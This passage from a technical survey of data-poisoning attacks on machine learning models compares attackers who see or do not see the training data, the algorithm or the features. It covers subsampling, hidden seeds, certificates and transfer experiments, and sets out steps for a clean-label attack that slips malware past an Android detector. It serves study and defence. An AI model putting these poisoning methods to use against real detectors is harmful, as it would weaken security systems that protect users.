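The other is computing time, because the tester that benefits from secrecy includes a search that is not feasible on large datasets. Canonne and colleagues also give a fast tester, whose running time grows with the square of the input size, but it needs as many samples as the data-aware formula requires. They then prove that no "low-degree" algorithm, a class that includes many known efficient methods, can succeed with fewer samples, even against an attacker weaker than the data-oblivious one. This is strong evidence that the same limit applies to efficient algorithms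 in general, though it does not rule out a fast method of some other kind. In the example, a defender limited to the known fast methods needs about 100 million samples whether or not the attacker has seen the data.

### Subsampling in place of secrecy

*On the power of adaptivity in statistical adversaries* (Blanc, Lange and colleagues, 2022) asks whether a learner that is vulnerable to an attacker who has seen the sample can always be changed to resist that attacker. The paper describes the difference between data-oblivious and data-aware attackers as whether the poisoning strategy is chosen before or after the sample is drawn. Against a data-oblivious attacker, the learner has to succeed on most samples for each poisoning strategy, whereas against a data-aware attacker it has to draw a sample on which it succeeds for every poisoning at once.

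In one of their examples, the difference is very large. An algorithm receives a sample of fair coin tosses and answers "yes" if the number of heads is a multiple of 100. Suppose there are 10,000 tosses and the attacker may change 1% of them. A data-aware attacker counts the heads and changes at most 50 tosses to reach the nearest multiple of 100, so the answer is always "yes". A data-oblivious attacker can only make the coin slightly unfair. The number of heads still varies by about 50 in either direction, so the answer is "yes" only about 1% of the time.

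The victim can prevent this by collecting more tosses than the algorithm needs and running it on a random selection. Suppose the victim collects a million tosses, lets the attacker see them all and change 1% of them, and then picks 10,000 at random. The attacker can set the number of heads in the million, but the number in the selection is random again. "Yes" therefore comes up about 1% of the time, so seeing all the data gives the attacker almost no advantage.

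Blanc and colleagues proved that subsampling works in this way for any algorithm if the attacker can only add examples. They also proved that *statistical query* algorithms, which use the data only to estimate averages, need no change. For other kinds of corruption they left a conjecture, which Blanc and Valiant (2026) proved in *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent*, a paper that first appeared in 2024 and was revised in October 2026.

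Take any algorithm that uses n examples. Blanc and Valiant's modified version collects m examples and runs the original on n of them, chosen at random. They prove that if

m = O(n⁴(ln d)²/ε⁴),

then a data-aware attacker on the modified version can do as much as a data-oblivious attacker on the original, to within ε. More exactly, for any yes-or-no test of the output, the highest probability of a "yes" that the attackers can bring about differs by at most ε. In this formula d is no longer a dimension. It is the number of different values to which the attacker may change a given example. If the attacker can only delete examples, d is 2, because each example either stays or goes. If the attacker can replace an example with anything, d is the number of possible examples. The attacker's share of the data stays the same, so a larger sample also means more poison.

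Blanc and Valiant's conclusion that private data is not much more robust than public data holds only if "not much" allows for a polynomial increase in the amount of data, which can be enormous. Ignoring constants and the other factors, a developer with a billion examples could train on about 180, the fourth root of that number. For Deng and colleagues' synthetic problem, with 300 rows of 500,000 features stored as 32-bit numbers, the formula gives about 10²⁴ rows even before dividing by ε⁴.

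The formula is an upper bound, and much less data may be enough, but some increase is unavoidable. Canonne and colleagues' results imply that a mean test that needs n samples against a data-oblivious attacker can need about n^(4/3) against a data-aware one. Blanc and Valiant show a larger gap for a simpler task, estimating how many values a uniform distribution can take. If there are N values, repeats begin to appear after about √N samples, and the learner can estimate N from their frequency. An attacker who can see the sample and delete points can remove the repeats, so the learner then needs about N samples, roughly the square of the original number.

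The result with the factor ln d does not settle what happens when there are infinitely many possible examples. Lechner, Bie and Kamath (2025), in *On the Learnability of Distribution Classes with Adaptive Adversaries*, constructed a family of distributions on an infinite domain that a learner can still estimate when a data-oblivious attacker adds examples without seeing the sample. The error is then proportional to the attacker's share of the data, but no learner can guarantee this against a data-aware attacker who adds examples, however much data it collects.

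Their proof starts with an attacker who deletes points. Suppose that, after the deletions, samples from two quite different distributions p and q look the same. An attacker who can only add points can get a similar effect by adding to a sample from p the kind of points that the first attacker would have deleted from a sample from q. Lechner and colleagues also build a single attack that defeats every learner for this family without knowing the learner or the true distribution. In terms of the knowledge tuple, D is enough for this attack, so knowing M adds nothing.

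Lechner and colleagues call their problem somewhat contrived. Computers also store data with finite precision, so the number of possible examples is finite in practice, and Blanc and Valiant's theorem applies once the data is rounded. But ln d is still large for data with many features, as in the 500,000-feature example.

These results are consistent with those of Deng and colleagues because the papers fix different things. Deng and colleagues fix the learner, LASSO run on all n rows, and ask how often each attacker succeeds. The other papers fix the task and let the victim choose a different learner or collect more data. Blanc and colleagues discuss the LASSO result and point out that the same learner would withstand the data-aware attacker if it trained on a random subsample of a large enough dataset.

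| Result | Held fixed | What the victim may change | What hiding the sample gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deng and colleagues | LASSO and the number of rows | Nothing | The attacker's chance of winning can fall from near 1 to near 0 |
| Canonne and colleagues | The task of testing a Gaussian mean | The learner and the number of samples | Fewer samples, if computing time is unlimited |
| Blanc and Valiant | Any task with finitely many possible examples | The learner and the number of samples | At most a polynomial saving in samples, for fixed d and ε |
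| Lechner and colleagues | A task on an infinite domain | The learner and the number of samples | Learning becomes possible at all |

Secrecy may help a developer who has already gathered all the available data and chosen a learner, which is the situation Deng and colleagues describe. It helps less if data is plentiful and the developer can do without most of it.

### Hidden and visible random seeds

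With subsampling, the victim can publish the data but has to keep the random seed hidden. The attacker has to poison the large sample before the learner picks which examples to use. An attacker who could predict that choice would aim all the poison at the chosen examples.

The value of a hidden seed is clearest for targeted attacks. *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* (Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues, 2022) studies an attacker who sees the whole training sample, knows which input the model will face, and may replace a share η of the training examples. If some rule in the class being learned labels everything correctly, the learner does not need randomness. The paper gives a deterministic learner whose error is at most proportional to η times the class's *VC dimension*, a measure of how flexible the class is (the largest number of inputs that its rules can label in every possible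 way). No learner can do better by more than a constant factor, even with a hidden seed, because some inputs are so rare in the training data that the attacker can relabel every copy without exceeding the share η.

Deterministic learners can fail badly in the *agnostic* setting, where no rule is perfect. Hanneke and colleagues show this with a coin. The attacker picks the coin's bias, and someone tosses it n + 1 times. The attacker sees all the tosses and changes some of the first n. The learner then has to guess the last toss from those n.

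A deterministic learner always gives the same answer to the same sequence. It must answer "tails" to a sequence of all tails and "heads" to one of all heads, or it would fail even without an attack. As the coin's bias goes from always tails to always heads, the probability that the learner answers "heads" rises continuously from 0 to 1, so at some bias it is exactly one half. The attacker picks a coin with that bias. A theorem of Talagrand's then implies that almost every sequence can be turned into one that gets the opposite answer by changing a small fraction of the tosses. For a million tosses, about 3,800 changes, or 0.4% of the data, are enough in all but about one sample in a million. Because the attacker knows the last toss, it can make the learner guess that toss wrong almost every time, whereas always guessing the likelier side would be wrong at most half the time.

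This is the worst case. Hanneke and colleagues also give a deterministic learner for the agnostic setting. Its error is at most a constant multiple of the best rule's error, plus a term proportional to η times the VC dimension. This bound can be useful when the best rule is wrong 1% of the time, but it is uninformative when the best rule is wrong nearly half the time, as with the coin.

They left open whether randomness would help. Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues (2025), in *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning*, proved that it does. For the coin, the learner picks about 1/η tosses at random and answers with the majority. If η is 0.4%, that is 250 tosses, of which the attacker has changed one on average. Among 250 fair tosses, heads and tails typically differ by about 16, and one changed toss moves the difference by two, so the attack rarely changes the majority. The learner's error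 exceeds the best possible by an amount on the order of √η, or about 6 percentage points, whereas the deterministic learner was almost always wrong.

Taking the majority in a small subsample does not extend to more complicated classes, where a few changed examples may lead to a very different rule. Chornomaz and colleagues instead have the learner choose a rule at random, with a probability that falls exponentially with the rule's training error. Changing a small share of the examples changes each rule's training error only a little, so the probabilities change only moderately. This method is common in differential privacy, which limits how much any one person's data can affect an output. With it, the excess error is at most on the order of the square root of η times the VC dimension, up to logarithmic factors.

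No learner can do better by more than logarithmic factors, and for some distributions the problem recurs at infinitely many sample sizes, so more data doesn't solve it. The constants in the proof are also so large that, even for a class with VC dimension 1, the upper bound drops below 100% only when the attacker controls fewer than about four examples per million.

An attacker who knew the seed could defeat the learner that takes a majority of 250 tosses. The attacker would know which 250 tosses count and, with thousands of changes allowed, could rewrite them all. But Chornomaz and colleagues prove that any randomised learner can be rebuilt so that seeing the seed gives the attacker no advantage, even though a learner with a known seed looks just like a deterministic one.

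The rebuilt learner draws a single random number r between 0 and 1. It answers 1 if r is at most P, the probability that the original learner would answer 1 given the same training set and input, and otherwise answers 0. Suppose the correct answer is 1, P is 0.8 on the clean data, and the most damaging poison within the attacker's budget lowers P to 0.7. An attacker who cannot see r plants that poison, and the learner is wrong 30% of the time. An attacker who can see r can do no better, because that poison makes the learner answer 0 whenever r is above 0.7, and no poison within the budget does so when r is 0.7 or less.

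The argument holds only if the data distribution does not depend on the seed. In the coin game, the attacker picked a bias at the deterministic learner's threshold between two answers. With a random r, the threshold changes each time, and the attacker must choose a bias before learning where it is. The rebuilt learner also requires P. For a neural network, estimating P would mean training the network many times on the same data with different seeds, which is a lot of computation just to avoid keeping one seed secret.

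Huang and colleagues wrote in 2011 that they knew of no strong guarantee from randomising the learner. These proofs provide one, but for learners that few people use. Ordinary neural network training is also random, but it does not choose among rules with the probabilities that the proofs require.

### Guarantees against an attacker who knows everything

Another defense against an informed attacker is to prove that no poison of a given size can work. Such a proof for a particular model is called a *certificate*. For example, it might guarantee that no change to any 14 training examples would alter a particular prediction. Because the certificate covers every possible change, it holds whatever the attacker knows.

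Hanneke and colleagues' learner for the case with a perfect rule produces certificates of this kind. It divides the training data into separate parts, trains a model on each, and lets the models vote. Suppose there are 10,000 examples and the victim wants to tolerate changes to 10 of them, or 0.1%. The method makes 70 parts of about 143 examples each. A changed example affects only the model trained on its part, so 10 changes can alter at most 10 of the 70 votes. Computing the certificate only requires counting votes. If the vote on some input is 50 to 20, the attacker needs to flip 15 votes to force a tie, so the prediction is safe against changes to any 14 examples.

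Accuracy suffers because each model trains on so little data. Each part has about 1/(7η) examples however large the dataset is, so to tolerate 1% poison, each model has to train on about 14 examples. The guarantee also gets weaker as models become more flexible. A linear classifier on 1,000 features has a VC dimension of 1,001, so with 0.1% poison the product that limits the error is about 1, and the bound on average error is useless. A lopsided enough vote can still certify an individual prediction.

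Partitioning and voting require the developer to train in an unusual way. Other researchers try to certify ordinary gradient training. After each training step, most of their methods compute a range that is sure to contain the parameters, whatever the poison was. The guarantees are valid, but the ranges widen with each step and may become too wide to guarantee anything.

Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues (2026) avoid this loss in *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* by writing the whole process as one optimisation problem. Its variables include the poisoned examples, the parameters after every training step, and the predictions on the test data. Yes-or-no variables record which examples the attacker has changed. A general-purpose solver then looks for the poison that does the most damage. Any solution it finds is a working attack, so the worst case is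 at least that bad. The solver also computes a limit on the damage that no attack can exceed. If the best attack found reaches that limit, no attack can do more damage, and the limit gives the victim an exact guarantee.

Their attacker knows everything in the tuple, the parameters at every step of training and the random seed. Only the poisoning budget limits the attacker.

Sosnin and colleagues tested the method on linear models with at most 320 training examples and gave the solver an hour for each problem. In one test, the attacker flips labels in Halfmoons, an artificial dataset of 100 training points in two interlocking crescents. The solver proved that it had found the best attack only for budgets of up to five flips. There are about 75 million ways to choose 5 labels out of 100, and about 1.2 billion ways to choose 6. With larger budgets the solver ran out of time but still returned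 a valid upper limit on the damage, though that limit may overstate it. The earlier methods that track ranges could not guarantee any accuracy above 0% in these experiments, which Sosnin and colleagues attribute to the small datasets.

In another test, on 320 records of patients with diabetes, the attacker could change 50 of the recorded outcomes by a limited amount and tried to keep the model from converging. The best attack made the training loss swing up and down. Researchers can use an exact solution like this as the true worst case when they evaluate approximate attacks and looser certificates. As protection for a deployed model, it is limited by size and also because each guarantee covers only one random seed and one order of the data, so a developer who reshuffles the examples and retrains has to run the solver again.

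## Experiments on small models that withhold one kind of knowledge at a time

Proofs about hidden data apply to problems that theorists chose, so researchers use experiments to measure how much an item of the knowledge tuple helps an attacker on ordinary data. They run the same attack twice, once with the item and once with a substitute for it, and compare the damage. The experiments that set this pattern date from 2015 to 2018 and use linear models and small networks, which take little compute to retrain after each change to the poison.

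### Withholding the training data

A detector can recognise many malicious PDF files by the keywords that describe their internal structure. In *Is Feature Selection Secure against Training Data Poisoning?*, Xiao, Biggio and colleagues (2015) gave such a detector 114 features, each counting how often one keyword occurs in a file. The victim trained on 300 files with LASSO, ridge regression (which penalises squared coefficients) or the elastic net (which combines the LASSO and ridge penalties). One attacker had the victim's 300 files. Another knew the features and the algorithm but had 300 different files, drawn at random from the same pool of about 11,000. Both followed the implicit gradient and could add up to 75 poisoned files, or 20% of the resulting training set.

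With the full budget, LASSO's error rose from about 2% to 20%, and the error of the other two learners rose slightly less. Xiao and colleagues found "no substantial differences" between the two attackers. Random poison, made by copying training files and flipping their labels, did much less damage than either attacker. The substitute files therefore gave the attacker nearly all the useful information that the real ones would have.

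Both attackers also disrupted LASSO's choice of features. With less than 5% poison, the 30 features that LASSO ranked highest overlapped with its choice on clean data hardly more than two random sets of 30 out of 114 would, which is by about eight features. Deng and colleagues' attackers gained more from seeing the rows, but they were looking for the one feature that happened to be weakest in a particular sample, while Xiao and colleagues' attackers could succeed by making LASSO choose any wrong features.

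Xiao and colleagues kept λ, the strength of the penalty, fixed however much poison the attacker added, which later work found exaggerates the damage. In *Hyperparameter Learning under Data Poisoning* (2023), Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues let the victim tune λ on a small set of trusted examples while the attacker tuned the poison. The victim's λ rose as the poison increased, which dampened the attack. *Regularisation Can Mitigate Poisoning Attacks* (2020) had already reported this for the squared penalty. The attackers in the 2023 experiments had perfect knowledge, so the correction applies to the worst-case damage, not to the gap between real and substitute data.

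Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating Machine Learning*, made the comparison for regression, where the model predicts a number. Their datasets covered doses of the blood thinner warfarin (167 features), interest rates on loans (89) and house prices (275). They used 1,400 records from each, a third of them for training. Poison made up 4% to 20% of the training set. The full-knowledge attack multiplied the mean squared error by up to 156. With LASSO regression and 20% poison, the predicted warfarin dose changed by at least 139% for half of the patients.

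A second attacker designed the poison on a substitute training set. Jagielski and colleagues call this attacker black-box, but it was grey-box because it knew the features and the algorithm. The table gives the error this attacker caused divided by the error the full-knowledge attacker caused, for both optimised poison and StatP, which only samples extreme points.

| Dataset | Optimised, LASSO | Optimised, ridge | StatP, LASSO | StatP, ridge |
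|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warfarin | 1.09 | 1.30 | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| Loans | 1.03 | 1.10 | 1.11 | 0.99 |
| Houses | 1.78 | 0.48 | 1.03 | 0.89 |

In seven of the twelve comparisons, the attacker with substitute data did more damage. An attacker with the real data could have planted exactly the same points, so the full-knowledge search probably missed better poison. Gradient ascent stops at a local peak, and a different dataset can lead it to a higher one. The ratios therefore compare two imperfect searches rather than measure how much having the real data helps an attacker.

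The two most extreme ratios come from the house-price dataset, where the model had 275 features and fewer than 500 training records. Two samples that small can produce rather different models. The dataset has only 1,460 houses, so the substitute data was almost certainly a few hundred other houses from it. StatP's ratios varied less, from 0.89 to 1.11, probably because it uses the training data only for averages and covariances, which a modest sample can estimate.

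In these experiments, a defence protected the victim far more than secrecy did. Jagielski and colleagues' defence, TRIM, repeatedly refits the model while leaving out the points that fit worst, and it kept the error within 1% of the unpoisoned model's. *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses* (2020) presents a new black-box attack and a defence tested on 26 datasets. Müller, Kowatsch and Böttinger also concluded there that the defence effectively mitigates the attacks.

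### Withholding the learning algorithm

Muñoz-González and colleagues tested whether poison transfers between learners on two small security datasets. Spambase has 4,601 emails, each described by the presence or absence of 54 words. Ransomware has 530 programs that encrypt files for ransom and 549 harmless ones, each described by 400 yes-or-no features of what it does when it runs. The attacker could add up to 20 examples to the victim's 100 training examples. The learners were logistic regression, Adaline (a linear classifier that minimises squared error) and a small neural network.

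With full knowledge, the attacker raised the linear models' error on Spambase to as much as 30% with 15% poison, and the network's to as much as 25%. On Ransomware, the network seemed as vulnerable as the linear models. The researchers also computed the poison on one learner and added it to the training data of the other two. Poison computed on one linear model had a very similar effect on the other. It did less, but still noticeable, damage to the network. Poison computed on the network did the least damage when used against the linear models.

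This attacker still had the victim's true training set and began the search from copies of its examples with the labels flipped. The results therefore apply to someone who poisons a model trained on public data, but they provide little evidence about an outsider who must guess both the data and the learner.

Zhao, An and colleagues (2017), in *Efficient Label Contamination Attacks Against Black-Box Learning Models*, ran a larger version of this test with an attacker who changes only labels. To lower accuracy, the attacker first trains a model on the data with every label reversed, then looks for the flips that bring the victim's model closest in direction to that one. To use gradient ascent on these yes-or-no choices, the algorithm gives each example a number between 0 and 1, adjusts the numbers, and flips the labels of the examples with the highest ones. The attacker could flip 30% of the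 labels, which is a very large budget. On W8a, a text-like dataset with 300 features, the attack cut the accuracy of a support vector machine from 90% to 30%.

Zhao and colleagues designed attacks on five substitute models and tried each on eight victims. Three of the substitutes were linear and two used *kernels*, which let a classifier draw curved boundaries between classes. The table shows the victims' average accuracy by type of model, so lower numbers mean more successful attacks. The top row includes cases where the substitute and the victim were the same model.

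| Substitute and victim | Australian (690 examples) | Spambase (4,601) | Skin (5,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear to linear | 47% | 49% | 55% |
| Linear to kernel | 58% | 63% | 59% |
| Kernel to linear | 70% | 78% | 82% |

Muñoz-González and colleagues found the same order with a different attack and a neural network instead of the kernels. Demontis and colleagues later used measurements to explain why simple substitutes transfer better.

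Knowing the victim's algorithm did not always help. On Spambase, poison designed for a polynomial-kernel model left that model 76% accurate, while poison designed for a linear support vector machine brought it down to 62%, presumably because the search works better on the simpler model. On Skin, knowing the algorithm mattered a great deal in one direction. Label flips designed for a radial-basis kernel cut that model's accuracy to 38% but left a linear support vector machine at 94%. For nearest-neighbour classifiers, which copy the labels of the closest training examples, accuracy stayed near 70% with almost any substitute. The attacker also left 70% of the labels unchanged, so the choice of which labels to flip seems to have added nothing.

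*On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (2025) withholds more about the algorithm than earlier work did. The attacker knows only that the victim uses some linear classifier, not which one or how the victim trains it. The attacker tries to change a single prediction by changing training labels. Across 15 public datasets, the average share of labels that must change was as low as 3%. The paper's method also outperformed an existing tool that is given the victim's classifier and training procedure. But the paper's attacker, like Zhao and colleagues', works directly on the victim's training data.

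### Withholding the features

None of these attackers had to guess how the victim turned an email or a file into numbers. Security companies often keep exactly that secret, for instance by adding undisclosed features to a malware detector whose general design is public. Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues (2018), in *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?*, therefore described attackers along four dimensions whose initials spell FAIL:

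- **Features:** which features the attacker knows.
- **Algorithm:** which learning algorithm the attacker uses to design the poison.
- **Instances:** which labelled training examples the attacker has.
- **Leverage:** which features the attacker can change.

The first three correspond to X, M and D in the knowledge tuple. Leverage belongs to the attacker's capability.

To test the dimensions, Suciu and colleagues designed StingRay, a targeted clean-label attack. One of its victims was a copy of Drebin, a detector of malicious Android apps that uses a linear support vector machine and 545,333 features, such as the permissions an app requests. The attacker has a malicious app and wants the detector to pass it. The attack runs as follows:

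1. Choose a benign app whose features are already close to the malicious app's.
2. Add some of the malicious app's features to it, about ten in these tests, while keeping it harmless enough for antivirus programs to label it benign.
3. Retrain a substitute detector with all the poison made so far, and check whether it now passes the malicious app.
4. Repeat until it does or the budget runs out. Release the poison only if the substitute passes the app and its overall performance has barely dropped.

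The attacker could use up to 425 poisoned apps, or 0.5% of the training set. The other main victim was a small neural network that classified CIFAR-10 photographs with 78% accuracy. The attacker altered up to 64 images so that the network's inner layers represented them much like the target image. The researchers trained the network on clean data, then updated it with batches containing the poison. For these comparisons, they left out a StingRay step that discards poison that affects the classifier too much.

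The table shows how often the victim misclassified the target when the attacker launched only the attacks that had worked on the substitute. Where there are two numbers, the researchers tried two versions of the restriction.

| Restriction on the attacker | Photographs | Android apps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 50% |
| Knows only some features | 63%, 71% | 3%, 12% |
| Uses a different algorithm or settings | 65%, 67% | 33%, 35% |
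| Has only part of the training set | 68% | 27% |
| Uses substitute examples for some or all of it | 62%, 69% | 21%, 29% |
| Can change only some features | 70% to 78% | 32% |

For the Android detector, missing features reduced the attack's success rate the most. The attack worked 12% of the time when the attacker had all the training apps but only 60% of the features, and 29% of the time when the attacker had all the features but a completely different set of 43,865 apps. Testing on the substitute model would also have misled an attacker with 20% of the features, because the attack worked for 79% of the targets on the substitute but only 3% on the victim.

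A possible reason is that a linear detector adds up the weights of an app's features. Suppose ten features of a malicious app each count as one point, and the detector flags any app above three points. An attacker who knows six of the features may plant enough harmless apps to bring those six down to zero. The app then scores zero on the attacker's own detector. The victim's detector also counts the four features the attacker never saw, so it gives the app four points and still flags it.

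On the photographs, by contrast, none of the restrictions had a clear effect. Hiding the borders of the images from the attacker made little difference, perhaps because the object is usually in the middle. The researchers attacked only 100 images in each test, so a success rate of 70% has a standard error of about 4.6 percentage points, and most of the differences between the photograph results could be chance. The training software also processed examples in a varying order. Even the attacker with full knowledge expected 78% of the attacks to work, but only 70% did.

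Missing training examples hurt StingRay for a reason that doesn't apply to an availability attack. StingRay builds each poisoned app from a benign app that the attacker owns, and Suciu and colleagues think the poison works partly by reinforcing similar clean examples in the victim's training set. If the victim never trained on those examples, the poison has less to reinforce.

Leverage had its clearest effect on two other victim models, where the attacker otherwise knew everything. One model used Twitter posts and public databases to predict which software vulnerabilities criminals would exploit. An attacker who could post tweets but couldn't edit the databases succeeded 6% of the time. The other model predicted which organisations would suffer a data breach. Attacks on it succeeded 63% of the time in one scenario and 5% in another, where the attacker could influence fewer features. By comparison,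 restricting the Android attacker to features in the app's manifest, about 40% of the total, lowered success from 50% to 32%.

Later studies of malware detectors have mostly assumed that the attacker knows the feature set. In *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers*, Severi, Meyer and colleagues (2020) planted backdoors in detectors for Windows programs, PDF files and Android apps. In separate scenarios, they limited the attacker's access to the training data, the target model and its architecture. The attacker chooses a trigger by estimating how much each feature pushes a model towards "malicious" or "benign". The attack had high success rates in a number of scenarios, but the attacker always knew the feature set, which these estimates require.

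The tuple changes its meaning in one recent attack on models for tabular data. *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) reports that other researchers have planted strong backdoors in several kinds of model during training. Its own attack instead targets pretrained models that read a table of labelled examples when they make a prediction, and it puts the poison in that table. The parameters w exist before the attack starts, so stealing them could help the attacker directly.

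### Why substitute data cost so little in some tests

Using substitute data barely weakened the attack in Xiao and colleagues' experiments, but it reduced the number of successes by about two fifths in the best Android test. The attackers' different goals probably matter. Xiao and colleagues' attacker wanted errors of any kind, which many different sets of poisoned files can cause. StingRay had to move the boundary at one particular app, and that depends on the clean examples nearby.

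The budget differed as well. When poison makes up 20% of the training set, it can outweigh much of the clean data, so the details of that data matter less. At 0.5%, the attacker has to find places where the clean data does little to counteract the poison. None of these experiments varied the goal and the budget separately, so they don't show which explains more of the gap.

The ranking of which knowledge is most useful to hide is more reliable within the Android experiments, because the attacker's goal and the victim model stayed the same. Hiding 40% of the features protected the detector better than hiding the whole training set, which in turn protected it slightly better than hiding the algorithm. But these experiments used one linear model with half a million features, most of them absent from any given app. There is little reason to expect the same order for images, where neighbouring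 pixels carry much the same information.

### Substitutes from the same collection

A more basic weakness is that the substitute data came from the same source as the victim's data. Xiao and colleagues drew the victim's and the attacker's files at random from one pool, and Suciu and colleagues split one collection of Android apps. Such sets differ only by chance, and the difference shrinks as they grow. If a keyword occurs in 30% of the PDF files in the pool, its share in a random sample of 300 is typically off by 2.6 percentage points, and a sample four times as large halves that error. But if the keyword occurs in 60% of the files that a real attacker can find elsewhere, the error stays near 30 points however many of them the attacker collects.

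A random split also gives the attacker data prepared in the same way as the victim's. Xiao and colleagues extracted their 114 keywords from the first 1,000 files and gave the same list to attacker and victim. An attacker who built a list from another archive could end up with different keywords, and would then lack some of the victim's features as well as its data. Nelson and colleagues' Usenet word list was more realistic in this respect, although it stood in for a vocabulary rather than a training set.

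Labels also change over time. To check whether their poison would pass as clean, Suciu and colleagues built 19,632 altered Android apps from ones that the Drebin collection labels benign. For 7,785 of these, antivirus programs now flagged the original app as malicious, probably because they had been updated to detect it since the collection was made. Of the rest, the antivirus programs labelled 89% benign after the alteration. An attacker who labelled substitute apps at that later date would have trained on quite different labels from the victim's, even if the apps were the same.

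The small training sets also make these results hard to extrapolate. In Muñoz-González and colleagues' tests, each clean email was 1% of the victim's data, and the house-price tests had fewer than two training records per feature. Models fitted to so little data are easy to change by poisoning. They also vary a lot from sample to sample, which makes a substitute less accurate. A larger training set weakens both effects, but these experiments don't show which would weaken faster.

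Finally, each test withheld one kind of knowledge and gave the attacker the rest. The attacker without the algorithm had the exact training set, and the attacker without the training set had the exact features and algorithm. An outsider usually lacks several of these at once. A substitute detector that uses the wrong features and is trained on the wrong apps could be much worse than one with only one of these faults, and the results of the separate tests can't be combined to predict how much worse.

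## Measurements of why attacks built on a substitute model transfer

In the experiments on small models, poison designed on a linear substitute usually worked on other learners, and poison designed with substitute data sometimes did more damage than poison designed with the real data. To find out why, Demontis and colleagues derived a formula for how much of an attack's effect carries over from the substitute to the victim, then measured the quantities in it.

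### From two gradients to one cosine

Take a single poison point x_c, and let A be the victim's held-out loss after retraining. Let g be the gradient of A with respect to x_c, which runs through retraining. If the attacker moves the point by a small vector δ, then approximately

A(x_c + δ) ≈ A(x_c) + δᵀg.

Suppose the attacker may move the point a distance ε. A white-box attacker moves it straight along g, so δ = εg/‖g‖, and the loss rises by

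ε gᵀg/‖g‖ = ε‖g‖.

A black-box attacker only has the substitute's gradient ĝ and moves the point along that, so δ = εĝ/‖ĝ‖. The victim's loss then rises by

ε ĝᵀg/‖ĝ‖ = ε‖g‖ cos θ,

where θ is the angle between the two gradients. The black-box gain is therefore the white-box gain multiplied by cos θ.

For example, suppose the poison point has two features, with g = (0.3, 0.4) and ε = 0.1. The length of g is 0.5, so the white-box attacker raises the loss by 0.05. If the substitute's gradient is (0.8, 0.6), the cosine is 0.96 and the black-box attacker raises the loss by 0.048. If the substitute's gradient is (1, 0), the cosine is 0.6 and the increase is 0.03. If it is (0.8, −0.6), the two gradients are at right angles and the loss does not increase. The length of the substitute's gradient does not affect the increase, because the attacker uses only its direction.

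This is why the attacker in the one-parameter regression lost nothing by computing a gradient of 0.152 instead of 0.188. With one feature, the cosine can only be 1 or −1, but with more features it can take any value in between. Two unrelated directions in the space of 784-pixel digit images typically have a cosine of about 1/28, so an arbitrary substitute would keep less than 4% of the gain.

The cosine applies when the limit is on the total distance. If each feature may instead change by up to ε, only the signs of the gradient's components matter. The substitute gradient (0.8, 0.6) has the same signs as g, so both attackers would plant the same point.

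### What they measured

The formula contains two of the three quantities that Demontis and colleagues measured. *Gradient size*, S = ‖g‖, depends only on the victim and limits what any attacker can gain from a small move. *Gradient alignment*, R = cos θ, depends on both the victim and the substitute.

The third quantity, *loss variance*, describes the substitute. The attacker's sample is only one of many that the same source could have produced, and a substitute trained on another sample would have a different loss at the same attack point. The variance of that loss over redrawn training sets is

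V = E[ℓ̂²] − (E[ℓ̂])².

If V is large, a point that looks damaging on one substitute may be harmless on another, and so may also be harmless on the victim. S and V can be compared only between models trained with the same algorithm.

Demontis and colleagues first defined all three for *evasion attacks*, in which the attacker alters an input to a trained model. The loss is computed on that one input, and the model's parameters stay fixed. For poisoning, they replaced this loss with the retrained model's loss on held-out data.

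For poisoning, S also reflects how easily the poison shifts the parameters. A penalty on large parameters makes them harder to shift. For example, adding a penalty of 5w² to the one-parameter regression raises the Hessian from 10.25 to 20.25 and lowers the gradient at the poison point x_c = 0.5 from 0.188 to 0.073. R compares two gradients, each computed through a separate retraining on different clean data. V is the variance of an average over many held-out examples, which is probably why Demontis and colleagues found it low for most classifiers under poisoning.

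### Poisoning digits and faces

In the main poisoning experiment, the victim learned to tell handwritten 8s from 9s with 500 training images. The attacker had 1,000 validation images and could add up to 125 poisoned images to the training set, which would then make up 20% of it. The researchers measured the error on 1,000 other images and averaged it over ten random splits.

The paper designs poison on four learners: a linear support vector machine (SVM), logistic regression, ridge regression used as a classifier, and an SVM with a radial-basis kernel. Each has one version with a weak penalty and one with a strong penalty. A weak penalty lets the model fit its training data more closely, which the paper calls higher *complexity*. The table gives the victim's error with 20% poison. Without poison, the error was between 3% and 5%.

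| Victim | White-box attack | Same learner and penalty, substitute data | Best of the eight substitutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM, weak penalty | 34% | 29% | 41% |
| Linear SVM, strong penalty | 9% | 9% | 26% |
| Logistic, weak penalty | 31% | 32% | 37% |
| Logistic, strong penalty | 28% | 26% | 26% |
| Ridge, weak penalty | 32% | 30% | 34% |
| Ridge, strong penalty | 32% | 30% | 31% |
| Kernel SVM, weak penalty | 37% | 42% | 42% |
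| Kernel SVM, strong penalty | 14% | 13% | 13% |

The first two columns of results show that having the victim's training data helped little if the attacker already knew the learner and its settings. The average error was 27% with the real data and 26% with substitute data. On a second task, recognising one person among photographs of six famous people, both averages were about 40%, and no victim's error differed by more than three points. However, as in the earlier experiments, the substitute images came from the same collection as the victim's.

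The choice of substitute model mattered far more. The weakly penalised linear SVM's error on digits ranged from 10% to 41%, depending on which of the eight models the attacker used.

Demontis and colleagues concluded that the best substitutes for poisoning are generally those that match the victim's complexity, and they advise an attacker to find out how strongly the victim penalises its parameters. The digit results at 5% poison support this conclusion, since a substitute with the same learner and penalty as the victim was the best or joint best for seven of the eight victims. At 20% poison, such a substitute was best for only three victims. The best substitute for all six linear victims at that level was a strongly penalised logistic or ridge model, an exception the paper notes.

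The victim's own complexity had a clearer effect. With 5% poison, the white-box attack raised error to 30% on the weakly penalised linear SVM but only to 6% on the strongly penalised one. Loss variance was a less useful measure. Among SVM substitutes, those with *higher* variance produced more transferable poison.

The researchers also added the poison to the training data of random forests and neural networks, for which they had no white-box attack for comparison. On digits, no attack raised a random forest's error above 6% or a network's above 12%. Poison made with the strongly penalised logistic substitute, which was among the best against linear victims, had almost no effect on the networks. Demontis and colleagues suggest that large models can fit these outlying examples without changing how they classify the rest. On faces, however, poison from the same substitute raised the error of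 two of the networks from about 17% to 33%.

### How a transferred attack can beat a white-box one

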